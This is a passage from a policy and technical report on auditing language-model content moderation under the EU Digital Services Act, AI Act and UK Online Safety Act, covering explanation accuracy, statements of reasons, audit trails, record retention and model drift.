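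The strongest models did much better, citing enough to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of cases. Asking for every applicable rule also helped the weaker models, and a platform can easily add that instruction to its prompt. Whether a check caught bad explanations also depended on its wording. When Arunkumar V asked other models whether the stated reasons were correct, they approved nearly every explanation, but a strong model found the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

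Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, found a similar gap in tasks that involved policies, contracts and regulations. Across six models, an average of 40.2% of the answers that reached the correct decision left out or misstated part of the required grounds. This standard is strict, because it also counts answers that gave sufficient reasons but did not cover every required condition. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the best of 18 automated evaluators would rank the complete one higher only about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

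Models may also cite too narrow a set of rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave models the 177 rules of the social network Bluesky and 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Gemma 4 never cited 50% of the rules, Qwen 3.5 never cited 47%, and 40% were cited by neither. Some of those rules may have been irrelevant to the posts. But among the rules explaining the policy's purpose, the models mostly cited a handful under headings such as "Safety First", and a user can do little with a notice that cites only a general principle.

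### Fluent explanations can mislead reviewers

If a model also explains its label to human reviewers, a persuasive but wrong explanation can pass its mistake on to them. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, recruited 2,400 people in the United States to rate 100 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to argue either that the tweet was hateful or that it was not.

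| Explanation shown | Average rating of non-hateful tweets | Average rating of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Ratings run from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), and the table covers the shorter of two explanation styles. A one-sided explanation moved ratings by up to half a point, while showing both sides barely changed the averages.

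Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. That figure is less convincing, because they counted a tweet as misclassified when its majority label differed from the one given by a separate group that saw no explanation. With only three raters per tweet, some labels would have differed even without explanations. The raters were also crowd workers rather than trained moderators, and GPT-3 is several generations old. Newer models write more fluently, which could make their wrong explanations more persuasive.

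Kath and colleagues list two remedies. A platform can show reviewers an argument for each side, or use "cognitive forcing", for example by making reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. But two arguments take longer to read, and in the experiment, 69 of 300 people who received the longer two-sided explanations did not scroll to the end.

### What Articles 17 and 20 require

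Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform must send a statement of reasons when it restricts a post or account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must contain:

- the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post or the platform found it on its own initiative;
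- any use of automated means, both to find the post and to decide about it;
- the law or contractual term that the platform applied, and why the post breaks it;
- the ways to challenge the decision, such as an internal complaint, an outside dispute body or a court.

The statement of reasons under Article 17 must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and it must allow the user to make effective use of the available remedies. The platform must justify its decision but disclose only a few facts about what caused it. If it used automation to make the decision, it must say so, but it does not have to identify the model or give the score the post received. If a person makes the decision and a language model only writes the explanation, Article 17 does not clearly require the platform to disclose the model's role.

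Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt, but very large platforms are not. In its March 2026 announcement, Meta promised a human decision only on appeals against disabled accounts, whereas Article 20 also covers complaints about single posts.

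The better reading of "supervise" is that a person must contribute to each decision on a complaint, because the ban on purely automated means applies to the decisions themselves. A platform might still argue that it complies if staff monitor a model that decides complaints and check a sample of its work. The reviewer must also have enough time, information and authority to disagree with the model, or the review is nominal. Huang cites figures of 10 to 30 seconds per item for ordinary moderators, which is enough to identify an obvious scam but hardly enough to decide whether a user was quoting a slur.

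### The public database of statements

Article 24(5) requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's DSA Transparency Database. Each entry records details such as the restriction, the ground for it, the type of content and the date. Separate fields show whether software found the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

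When Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own reports, they used 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. Besides the missing entries, they found several contradictions about automation:

- Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but did not mark a single statement as fully automated.
- X marked nearly all its statements as not automated, although it took practically all of these decisions on the day the content appeared. The researchers consider this implausible.
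- YouTube's two sources agree closely on the number of actions against advertisements, at 49 million and 48 million, but differ widely on the share that was automated.

The YouTube case is the most informative because missing entries cannot explain the difference between the two sources. The distinction between full and partial automation cannot explain it either, since the researchers counted both as automated. So either one source is wrong, or YouTube defined automation differently in each. An outsider cannot tell which, but an auditor can compare both sources with YouTube's internal log.

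X also submitted statements only about illegal content, and none for the 20.9 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative under its terms. Half of X's statements reached the database more than 30 days after the decision, and half of TikTok's took more than 17 days, although the law requires submission "without undue delay".

The database is a poor guide to the quality of the reasons platforms give users. Trujillo and colleagues mention earlier studies that found platforms mostly cited a breach of their terms without naming the provision. The notice to the user may have been more specific, but a researcher who has neither the notice nor the post cannot check.

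### Decisions that look automated

HateAid, a German organisation that supports people affected by online abuse, looked for signs of automation from outside the platforms. For *Rights without reach*, it reported 301 posts to five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025, all of which its lawyers considered illegal. It also filed 134 internal complaints when platforms left posts up.

In 2024, TikTok answered 62% of the reports it processed, and 76% of the complaints, after exactly 30 minutes. Other answers came after exact multiples of half an hour, such as one day, seven hours and 30 minutes. TikTok never told HateAid that it had used automation, although Article 16(6) of the DSA requires platforms to disclose this to people who report illegal content. TikTok says that software first checks such reports against its own guidelines and that a person reviews those in which the software finds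 no violation. This process may explain some of the timings, but it doesn't explain why TikTok failed to disclose the automation.

The exact intervals are a good reason to inspect TikTok's records, especially for the complaints, where a purely automated decision would be unlawful even if TikTok disclosed it. They don't prove that software decided, because TikTok might hold back a reviewer's decision and send it when a timer expires.

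HateAid also suspects automation at X, which says that people review all reports but handled 30% of them in under ten minutes. This evidence is weaker, because a reviewer can judge a short insult in less than a minute if no queue has built up.

### What dispute bodies' results mean

Users who disagree with a platform's decision can turn to a certified dispute body under Article 21. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide, and their decisions do not bind the platform. HateAid took 50 cases to four of these bodies, all about posts that platforms had refused to remove.

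| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The body found the post illegal and asked the platform to remove it | 20 |
| The platform had already removed the post during the proceedings | 4 |
| The body rejected the request | 1 |
| No decision by the end of the study | 25 |

The bodies disagreed with the platforms in 20 of the 25 cases they decided (80%), or 20 of 21 (95%) excluding posts that had already disappeared. These 20 cases were 40% of the 50 submitted. Platforms removed the post in 13 of the 20 cases in which a body asked them to.

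None of these percentages measures how often platforms are wrong. HateAid's lawyers chose posts that were very likely illegal, and HateAid pursued only those that the platform had left up. Ordinary users bring weaker cases, and many never learn that dispute bodies exist. The bodies' decisions also differ because User Rights, based in Germany, considered whether posts were illegal, while Appeals Centre Europe checked only whether they broke the platform's terms. Because HateAid always asked for removal, its results don't cover users whose permitted posts were removed.

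Success rates for internal complaints should be read with the same caution. HateAid won 24% of its complaints in 2024 and 7% in 2025. The European Commission's figure of 30% covers all appealed decisions, which are a different mix of cases, so it does not contradict HateAid's figures. Some users cannot complain at all. HateAid found a complaint procedure at YouTube for reported videos but none for reported comments.

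### Testing the reasons, the automation label and the human review

To test whether notices give users the right reasons, an auditor has independent reviewers read a sample of removed posts without seeing the notices and list every rule each post breaks. The auditor then compares these lists with the notices. Suppose the reviewers agree with 470 of 500 removals, but 40 of those notices cite the wrong rule. Precision is 94%, but only 86% of the removals were both correct and correctly explained. The auditor should also count notices that cite one rule the post broke but omit another.

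This comparison tests only the justification. To investigate what caused the decision, the auditor can replace the passage cited in the explanation with neutral words and run the post again. If the system still removes the edited post, and the post breaks no other rule, the explanation probably missed what caused the decision. Testing pairs of posts that differ in only one detail, such as the group they name, can reveal causes missing from the explanation.

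To check the automation label, the auditor takes statements marked "not automated" and looks for evidence that a person opened the post and chose an outcome. A reviewer's name in a log is not enough if software filled in the decision and the reviewer approved fifty posts with one click. The auditor should also look for suspicious timing, such as decisions made at exactly regular intervals or thousands made by one reviewer in an hour. The notice, the database entry and the published totals should also be checked for agreement.

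Testing human review is harder, because a low rate of disagreement can mean either that the model makes few mistakes or that reviewers miss many of them. Reviewers who overturn 3% of a model's removals may be catching most of its mistakes if 4% of the removals are wrong, but they are catching at most one in five if 15% are wrong.

An auditor can measure how much the model's label and explanation mislead human reviewers by running an experiment on copies of posts, so that no real user is affected. Independent reviewers select 200 posts that the policy clearly permits. Half of the platform's reviewers see them with a false "hateful conduct" label and a fluent explanation, and the other half see only the posts and the policy. If the first group removes 35% of the posts and the second removes 10%, the label and explanation have added 25 percentage points of error. A similar test with prohibited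 posts labelled "no violation" would show whether reviewers also miss abuse when the model does.

Reviewers must also be free to act on their judgement. The auditor should ask whether reviewers need a supervisor's approval to overrule the model, whether overruling it lowers their performance score, and whether those handling a complaint can see the user's argument and the surrounding conversation. The auditor can also submit test complaints that add decisive new context, such as proof that a slur was a quotation, and count how often the outcome changes.

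### Whether detailed reasons help evaders

The justification that Article 17 requires gives people little help in getting around the rules. Telling users that a post broke the rule on slurs, and which words broke it, reveals little that they could not learn from the published policy and the removal itself. Platforms have a sound objection to disclosing some causal information, because it would teach people how to avoid detection. If a notice revealed that a misspelling lowers a post's score from 0.97 to 0.80, harassers would misspell their slurs.

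People who want to evade a filter can also post variants and see which ones stay up. HateAid describes "algospeak" on TikTok, in which users replace letters or words with emojis and foreign characters that human readers easily understand. In 2024, HateAid reported clearly illegal posts of this kind, and TikTok gave no decision on 71% of them for at least three months, so evasion was evidently working without detailed notices.

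Explanations may also improve behaviour. Huang cites research in which users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. They may have learned the rules or learned to hide violations, and a platform could find out which by having people read a sample of those users' later posts.

The DSA already allows for cases where the objection to giving detailed reasons is strongest. Platforms do not have to send statements of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in large volumes, such as spam, and other statements need only be as specific as reasonably possible. A platform can therefore withhold scores, cut-offs and detection signals from users while still naming the rule and the offending passage. The objection does not justify withholding those details from the platform's auditor or the staff who decide complaints.

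## Records of versions and decisions

An auditor can examine the score, cut-off and prompt behind a removal only if the platform kept them. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, months later, which system made a decision and why that system was in use on real posts, including who approved it and on what evidence. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that organisations often cannot answer such questions after something goes wrong, because the information is scattered across test logs, configuration files and emails.

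A platform needs two kinds of record. The version register is a dated list of every change to any part of the moderation system. A decision record is an internal entry that shows how the platform made one moderation decision. Each decision record should name the register entry in force at the time of the decision, so that the platform doesn't have to copy its whole policy into every record.

### Reconstructing a decision and reproducing its output

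A platform reconstructs a decision by establishing from its records what the model received, what it returned and what people then did. It reproduces an output by running the same input through the same model again and getting the same answer. Once a supplier has withdrawn a model, its customers can still reconstruct old decisions but can no longer reproduce the outputs. If a newer model also labels an old comment "hateful conduct", the platform learns nothing from this about the system that removed the comment.

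Even when the original model is still available, the same input can produce a different output, for several reasons:

- Random choice: unless the temperature is zero, the software draws each word at random according to the probabilities the model has calculated. If "hateful" has a probability of 60% and "permitted" 40%, repeated runs will give both labels.
- Rounding: computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. A supplier's servers often process many requests together, and the size of the group can change the order. The differences are tiny, but they can decide between two almost equally likely words or move a score from 0.9499 to 0.9501 when the cut-off is 0.95.
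- Changes at the supplier: the supplier may alter a safety filter or its serving software while the model's name stays the same.
- Differences in the input: a prompt that looks identical may contain today's date, precedents from a store that has since grown, or a gap where another user has deleted the parent post.

A single rerun is therefore weaker evidence than a hundred reruns on the restored March version. If the original label comes back 97 times, the removal was typical of that system. If it never comes back, the system's true probability of producing it is probably below 3%, and the auditor should suspect that the record is wrong or that the restored version differs from the one that was live. Reruns only estimate how the system tended to behave, so the platform has to store the original output to know what the model returned in March.

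### The version register

The platform should record every change to the system, even one that seems trivial, such as reformatting the prompt. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording changes to prompts, safety policies and the sources a model retrieves information from, so that an investigator can see who made each change and when.

| Field | What the platform enters | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
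| Model name requested | The exact name in the platform's request, with the supplier and settings such as temperature | The settings can change decisions even if the model does not |
| Model reported as served | The name and any version code that the supplier's server returned | A general name can lead to different models in March and May |
| Policy and prompt | The full text of both, including examples and formatting, with a hash of each | The public policy is only part of the rule in force |
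| Thresholds | Every cut-off, by label, language and country | The same score can lead to removal, review or no action |
| Filters | Word lists, older classifiers and the supplier's safety filters | A filter may block a post before the model receives it |
| Routing rules | Which posts go to which model, which go to people and which skip review | A model can perform well on posts for which nobody tested it, or badly |
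| Test results | The test posts used, the error rates by language and group, and known weaknesses | An auditor can check what the platform knew at launch |
| Approver | The person or role, the reason for the change and any conditions | Somebody must be able to answer for the decision |
| Dates | Start and end, to the second, and the share of posts affected | Two versions can be live at once |
| Rollback | The version to restore if the change fails, who may restore it and whether anyone did | A brief return to an old version can explain an odd result |

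A hash is a short code calculated from a text. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single comma produces a completely different code. If the prompt a platform hands over in June has the same hash as the one recorded in March, the auditor knows the text is the same. But nobody can recover the text from the hash, so the register must contain both the text and the hash.

The register needs both the model name in the request and the name of the model that answered, because the requested name may be an alias, a general name that the supplier redirects to newer models. For instance, OpenAI's information sheet for its moderation model describes "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" but links to a documentation page for "omni-moderation-latest". A platform that recorded only "omni-moderation-latest" could not be sure later which model had answered. The platform should take the served name from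 the technical data returned with the answer rather than ask the model, since language models are often wrong about their own version. It still relies on the supplier to report that name accurately.

The date of a decision may not be enough to identify the version that made it. If a platform tests a new prompt on 10% of posts for two weeks, a removal in those weeks could have come from the old prompt or the new one. The decision record has to identify the version that handled that post.

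The approver's entry should include exceptions to the platform's own rules. Ojewale and colleagues call these exceptions risk waivers and limit them in time or scope. For example, a manager might approve a new prompt for German posts before anyone has tested it in German, on condition that the team does so within two weeks. An auditor who finds the waiver can ask for the test results. If the register contained only the prompt and the date, the auditor might assume the tests had taken place.

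### The decision record

For each decision, the platform should record:

- the content: the post or its hash, and the exact input the model received after software had assembled and shortened it;
- the time of the post, the first flag, the decision and any later change;
- the versions: the register entry for every component that handled the post;
- the label and the score, as the model returned them;
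- the explanation, if the model wrote one, and whether it came before or after the label;
- the human action: what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer chose and how long the review took;
- the notice: its full text, the rule it cited, the statement about automation and the matching entry in the EU's public database;
- the appeal outcome: who decided the complaint, what new information that person had and whether the decision changed.

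A hash of a post can confirm that a copy produced later is genuine, but no one can tell from the hash whether the post broke the rules. A platform that keeps only hashes therefore depends on the user to supply a copy.

If the log records only the post, and not the full input assembled for the model, it would hide faults such as a missing parent post. A complaint reviewer who sees the whole conversation may then conclude that the model misinterpreted it, when the model never received the parent post.

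The platform has to record decisions to leave posts up as well as decisions to remove them, though perhaps not all of them in full. When a model takes a reported post out of the review queue, no user loses anything and the platform sends no statement of reasons, so the decision can leave no trace. But the person who reported the post may complain, and an auditor needs these cases to measure missed violations.

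### A removal in March and an appeal in June

Suppose that on 3 March an engineer shortens the model's input to save computing costs, so the model no longer receives the post that a comment replies to. On 12 March, the model gives the comment about the slur on the train a score of 0.96, above the cut-off of 0.95 for automatic removal, and the comment disappears. On 18 May, the platform replaces the model because the supplier is retiring it. The user complains on 9 June, within the six months that the DSA allows.

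| Question in June | With full records | With the model name alone |
|---|---|---|
| Which system removed the comment? | The model, prompt, filters and thresholds in one register entry | The model, if the name was not an alias |
| What did the model receive? | The comment without its parent post | Unknown |
| Why did no person review it first? | The score of 0.96 exceeded the cut-off of 0.95 | Unknown |
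| Which rule applied? | The March policy, which allowed users to quote slurs in order to condemn them | Unknown, unless someone archived the March policy |
| Why was that version live? | A manager approved the shorter input after tests that included no quoted slurs | Unknown |
| Who else may be affected? | Users whose comments the system removed between 3 March and 18 May after cutting the parent post | Unknown |

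With full records, the platform can restore the comment, find the other removals and have people check them. It can also correct its tests, which changing the model in May would not have done alone. If the new model still receives the shortened input, the fault continues.

If the platform has only the model's name, it will probably run the comment through the new model. If that model returns "no violation", the result may differ because the old model was worse at recognising quotations, the prompt has changed, the parent post is back in the input, or results vary from run to run. The platform may restore the comment and still not know whether thousands of others should be restored too.

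Even full records contain the input and the score, but not the reason the model gave 0.96 instead of 0.80. To test whether the missing parent post caused the removal, someone would have to run the old model with and without that post, but the supplier has withdrawn the model.

Someone reviewing this user's case can decide whether the removal was right from the comment, the conversation and the March policy, without knowing which model made the decision. The auditor and the regulator need the version records because they have to find out how many other decisions went wrong in the same way.

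### An audit trail that reveals tampering

A platform that keeps its own register could alter it after a complaint to make it look better, without disclosing the change. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail partly to make such changes visible. The trail is a three-layer chronological record that links technical events to the human decisions behind them.

In the first layer, small programs called emitters send an entry to the log whenever something relevant happens, such as a test, a launch, a change of settings or an alarm from a filter. People also add entries when they approve a change, grant a waiver or attest to a fact, such as that an evaluation is complete. All entries have the same basic fields, including a time, an actor, a type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can collect all the entries about one system, even if they come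 from different sources.

The second layer stores the entries so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Each entry contains a hash calculated from its own content and from the hash of the entry before it:

new hash = SHA-256(content of this entry + previous hash)

Suppose entry 1 names Kim as the person who approved a prompt, and entry 2 records the launch. If someone later replaces Kim's name with another, the hash of entry 1 changes and no longer matches the hash included in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

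The third layer consists of tools that let the auditor check the chain, filter the entries, compare two versions and export the relevant part. The system can also log who looked at what. An industry or regulator can add requirements to the basic format, for example that no launch may appear in the log without an earlier approval.

The design lets several companies share logs. A supplier that does not want to open its own log can publish a signed reference to an entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. The platform's auditor can then confirm that the supplier's entry exists and matches the platform's log, without reading confidential material.

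Despite the chain, someone who controls the whole log can change entry 1 and recalculate every later hash. They can also remove the most recent entries, which leaves a valid, shorter chain. The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the platform, such as a timestamping service or the auditor. Ojewale and colleagues mention external timestamps and a ledger run by a neutral party as options, and at least one of them should be compulsory in moderation. Even then, a platform can enter false information or leave out an event.

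To demonstrate the design, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library. It records training and evaluation runs through a widely used training tool, logs requests to a running model and lets staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations from the command line. For each request, it stores hashes of the input and output, the response time and, if the operator wants, a short preview. A checking function recalculates the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

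The demonstration showed that an engineer can add basic logging to common tools with a few lines of code, but not that the method works for a large platform. Ojewale and colleagues report no measurements of storage, speed or cost, and they illustrate the benefits with imagined cases from a bank and a hospital. They did not test whether auditors reach better conclusions with such a log, and they acknowledge that a sequence of events does not prove that one event caused another.

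### Model cards and datasheets

Many developers already publish model cards and datasheets. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from and how its makers assembled it. Ojewale and colleagues class both as snapshots, which usually describe a model or dataset at one release and which staff often compile by hand.

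OpenAI's information sheet, for example, is dated 2 June 2026, but OpenAI ran the evaluations in it when it released the model on 26 September 2024, and warns that they do not cover newer datasets or models. For each category, the sheet gives only the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs and is 1 for a perfect model. The area is 0.95 for sexual content, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment.

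These numbers help a platform choose a model and show why it should be careful with threats. An auditor cannot use them to work out how many threats the platform missed in March, because that also depends on the platform's cut-off, its users' language and the other parts of its system. A supplier cannot know most of this, so a more detailed model card would not help.

Engineers' version control software and experiment trackers record code, data and settings in great detail, but often omit who approved a change and why. A platform can use these tools to fill in much of the register automatically. It can also attach the supplier's model card to the entry for the day it chose the model, and should save a copy of the card because the supplier may later replace the page.

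### What the law requires platforms to record

The DSA imposes duties that depend on good records, such as issuing statements of reasons, publishing moderation reports and deciding complaints, but it does not list the internal records a platform must keep about each decision or version. The closest requirement is in Article 34, which obliges very large platforms to keep the documents supporting their risk assessments for at least three years. Those assessments must consider moderation systems, so the documents may well include tests of a new language model, but they need not include records of individual removals.

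The European Commission's audit rules rely on platforms having usable records. For example, platforms should explain their "data and records structures" to the auditor. If a platform never recorded which prompt was in use, the auditor can criticise the gap but cannot fill it. An order to preserve documents during an investigation cannot recover the missing records either.

The rules on complaints and audits indirectly imply some minimum periods for keeping records. Users have at least six months to complain, so a platform that deletes a decision record after 30 days will often have to decide complaints without it. The yearly audit covers twelve months, and the auditor may need the record of a decision from the first week more than a year after it was made. A platform could still argue that these practical consequences do not amount to a duty to keep records.

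The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 is more explicit about record-keeping but no more detailed about decisions. Under sections 23 and 34, as summarised in *Record keeping and review guidance* from Ofcom, the British regulator, services must keep written records of their risk assessments for illegal content and, where applicable, for risks to children. They must also record which measures they have taken from Ofcom's codes of practice or, if they chose an alternative, what it was and how it meets the relevant duty. These records need not show which model removed a particular post.

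*Record keeping and review requirements under the UK's Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes an earlier draft of Ofcom's record-keeping guidance, which asked for durable, accessible records. Services must also review their compliance as soon as practicable after a significant change to their design or operation. A new moderation model could be such a change, and a platform without a version register might not notice it. Ofcom consulted on updated guidance for Category 1 services, which include large services that host users' posts, from 10 July to 2 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on updated guidance on record keeping* (2026).

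### The AI Act's logging rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to explicitly requiring traceability. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor how the system operates. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, companies that develop such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

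The law leaves the exact log fields open for most systems, but it is more specific about those that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. This list resembles part of a decision record for moderation, which suggests that lawmakers can specify such fields.

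Moderating users' posts is not a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, because it is not listed in *Annex III*. The annex lists uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and justice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the list is exhaustive and that only a formal amendment can extend it. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so adding or removing human review does not make moderation a listed use.

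Some related uses are harder to classify:

- Monitoring reviewers: AI systems that evaluate workers' performance and behaviour are high-risk. If a platform uses its model to score human reviewers, for example by how often they overrule it, that use may fall under the AI Act even though the moderation itself does not.
- Dispute bodies: a system that helps an outside dispute body apply the law to a case is high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Decisions of the dispute bodies under the DSA do not bind the platform, so a language model that helps to prepare them would normally fall outside.
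- Elections: a system is high-risk if its makers intend it to influence an election or how people vote, and people are directly exposed to its output. An incidental effect is not enough. A general rule against insults therefore stays outside even if it affects more supporters of one party than of another.

The election category is hard to apply when a platform writes a special prompt to remove posts that give a false polling date. The platform wants to protect voters from deception, but it also intends to affect turnout. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the advocacy group European Partnership for Democracy asks the European Commission to clarify how the rules apply to moderation and recommender systems tuned to suppress or amplify electoral content. The group expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

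Even the systems listed in Annex III do not have to comply with the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex) postponed the original date of 2 August 2026. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were late. The AI Act's recitals add that AI systems built into very large platforms should first be assessed under the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties, but the DSA does not list which moderation records a platform must keep.

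The simplest way to fill the gap would be to require every very large platform to keep the version register, and a decision record for each restriction and each complaint. The wording could follow Article 12. The detailed fields would be better listed in technical guidance, because a list of model settings from 2026 may soon be out of date.

### Privacy

Moderation records contain some of the most sensitive material on a platform. A removed post may disclose a stranger's address, and a user appealing a removal may reveal their religion or sexuality to prove that they were using a slur to describe themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also lets people demand erasure in many cases. The amended AI Act leaves these rules in place.

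This does not give platforms a general excuse for keeping no records, because the GDPR allows exceptions to erasure, for instance where a company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. Deciding a user's complaint is a clear purpose with a foreseeable end, but possible future usefulness is not, so a platform that kept every post forever in the name of accountability would have a weak case.

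Testing for equal treatment is difficult because it may require data about users' ethnicity or religion. Article 4a, which the July amendment added to the AI Act, allows companies, as an exception, to process such data to detect and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. The bias must be likely to cause serious harm, such as unlawful discrimination, and other data, including synthetic data, must be insufficient. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It also may not give other parties access to the data, so an outside auditor would need another legal basis to examine them. The platform does not need sensitive data where paired test sentences are enough.

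Replacing a post with its hash may not keep the text private. Many comments are short enough to guess, and anyone who guesses the text can calculate its hash and compare it with the recorded one. Using a key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

The platform can erase posts and still keep a log that nobody may alter by putting only hashes, versions and times into the chained log and storing the posts elsewhere under tighter access rules, which is close to what Ojewale and colleagues propose. If it encrypts each post with a separate key, it can erase the post by destroying the key, without breaking the chain.

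Records should also protect reviewers' privacy. An auditor needs to know whether one person approved 3,000 removals in an hour, but a code in place of the reviewer's name is enough for that. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers or users.

### Cost, retention periods and sampling

A rough calculation suggests that storage is not the main obstacle to logging billions of moderation decisions, at least for text. A platform that makes one billion decisions a day and stores 2 kilobytes for each would produce 2 terabytes of records a day, or 730 terabytes if it keeps them for a year. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 730 terabytes would cost about $175,000 a year.

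Copying a 5,000-word prompt (about 30 kilobytes) into every record would cost the platform another $2.6 million a year. Storing each prompt once in the version register avoids almost all of this cost. Images and videos need far more space, and securing and searching the records costs extra. A small platform makes fewer decisions but still needs someone to build the system.

Platforms can reduce cost and privacy risk by setting a separate retention period for each type of record. The periods below are suggestions, not legal requirements.

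| Record | What to keep | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Version register | Everything, including full prompts and test results | At least five years, since it contains little personal data |
| Removals and other restrictions | The full decision record, with the post and its context | Until the complaint period and any dispute have ended |
| Reported posts that stayed up | The full decision record | The same period |
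| The same cases afterwards | Versions, label, score and outcome for all; the text only for a random sample | Until the yearly audit is complete |
| Other posts that stayed up | The full decision record for a random sample; daily totals for the rest | Until the yearly audit is complete |

Some content, such as child sexual abuse material, falls under special rules, and a platform may not simply keep it for its auditors.

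A sample of records is enough to estimate error rates, but not to review individual complaints. If a platform kept one in 100,000 records, it would have a 0.001% chance of holding the record of a given removal. The platform therefore needs to keep a record of every restriction, at least until the user can no longer challenge it.

The same rate gives a useful sample of posts that stayed up. From a billion decisions a day, the platform would keep 10,000, or 3.65 million a year. If 0.22% of those posts were violations, as in the earlier recall example, a year's sample would contain about 8,000 missed violations. The platform should sample small languages more heavily and record the sampling rate for each.

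Software should randomly select which records to keep when the system makes each decision, before anyone knows whether the decision will cause trouble. If staff chose the records later, they could leave out embarrassing ones and make the system look better than it was. The version register should also include the sampling rule, because an auditor who does not know that the sampling rate changed will misread figures calculated from the sample.

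## How long an audit result stays valid when the model changes

An audit describes a moderation system as it was on certain dates. If an auditor measures an error rate of 3% in March and the supplier changes the model in May, the figure may be wrong by June, and nobody can tell this from the audit report. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines the temporal validity of an audit result as the period during which it accurately describes what the audited model name returns. Because each result has its own temporal validity, findings from one audit can expire at different times. A change of model does not affect a finding that a platform's notices omit the right to complain, but it may make an error rate for posts in Polish out of date.

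For moderation, the definition of a change has to cover the whole system, because a platform can also invalidate an audit result by editing the prompt or moving a threshold. A result can expire even when nobody changes the system. If users start replacing a slur with the name of a fruit, for example, the system catches fewer violations even though the model, prompt and thresholds are the same. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures that operators of AI systems tend not to notice, lists such shifts in the input alongside unannounced updates by the supplier.

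### Version drift and product drift

Version drift occurs when a model's behaviour changes but its name still refers to the same model. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service with a new safety filter but unchanged weights. Product drift occurs when a provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind a name. On 8 October 2026, Google began to redirect requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, so a customer's software would have kept running with a different model and shown no error message.

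Suppliers usually publish a date for product drift, so a platform can prepare for it. They seldom do so for version drift, and an auditor who has only the outputs often cannot tell which of the two has occurred. Some changes are also hard to classify. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run, among the possible modifications to a model in service. People can reasonably disagree about whether the quantised model is still the same one. The auditor does not have to settle this, because the old result no longer applies if the decisions have changed.

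A pinned version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, is a model name meant to keep pointing to one fixed model. Using one protects a platform from the changes that occur when an alias is redirected to another model. But the supplier still controls the servers, safety filters and default settings around the model. According to Facchini, OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. A pinned version also stops being available when the supplier retires it.

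Customers cannot see how often suppliers make such changes, but they can look for signs of them in a model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers call a model, every hour for more than four months. Each test recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to a single next word, which is cheap because the model has to produce only one word. The tests found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (15%). Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where customers might expect more stability. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

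These changes are only suspected, and many may be harmless for moderation. If the probability a model gives the label "hateful" falls from 93% to 91%, the researchers' method may detect a change, but the platform will usually get the same label.

### Facchini's experiments

Facchini tested how long the results of a bias audit stay valid, using start-up investment decisions. A language model received a short pitch and a founder's profile and decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. The names signalled gender and one of six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same three countries. Each run used 216 different profiles, each submitted 25 times.

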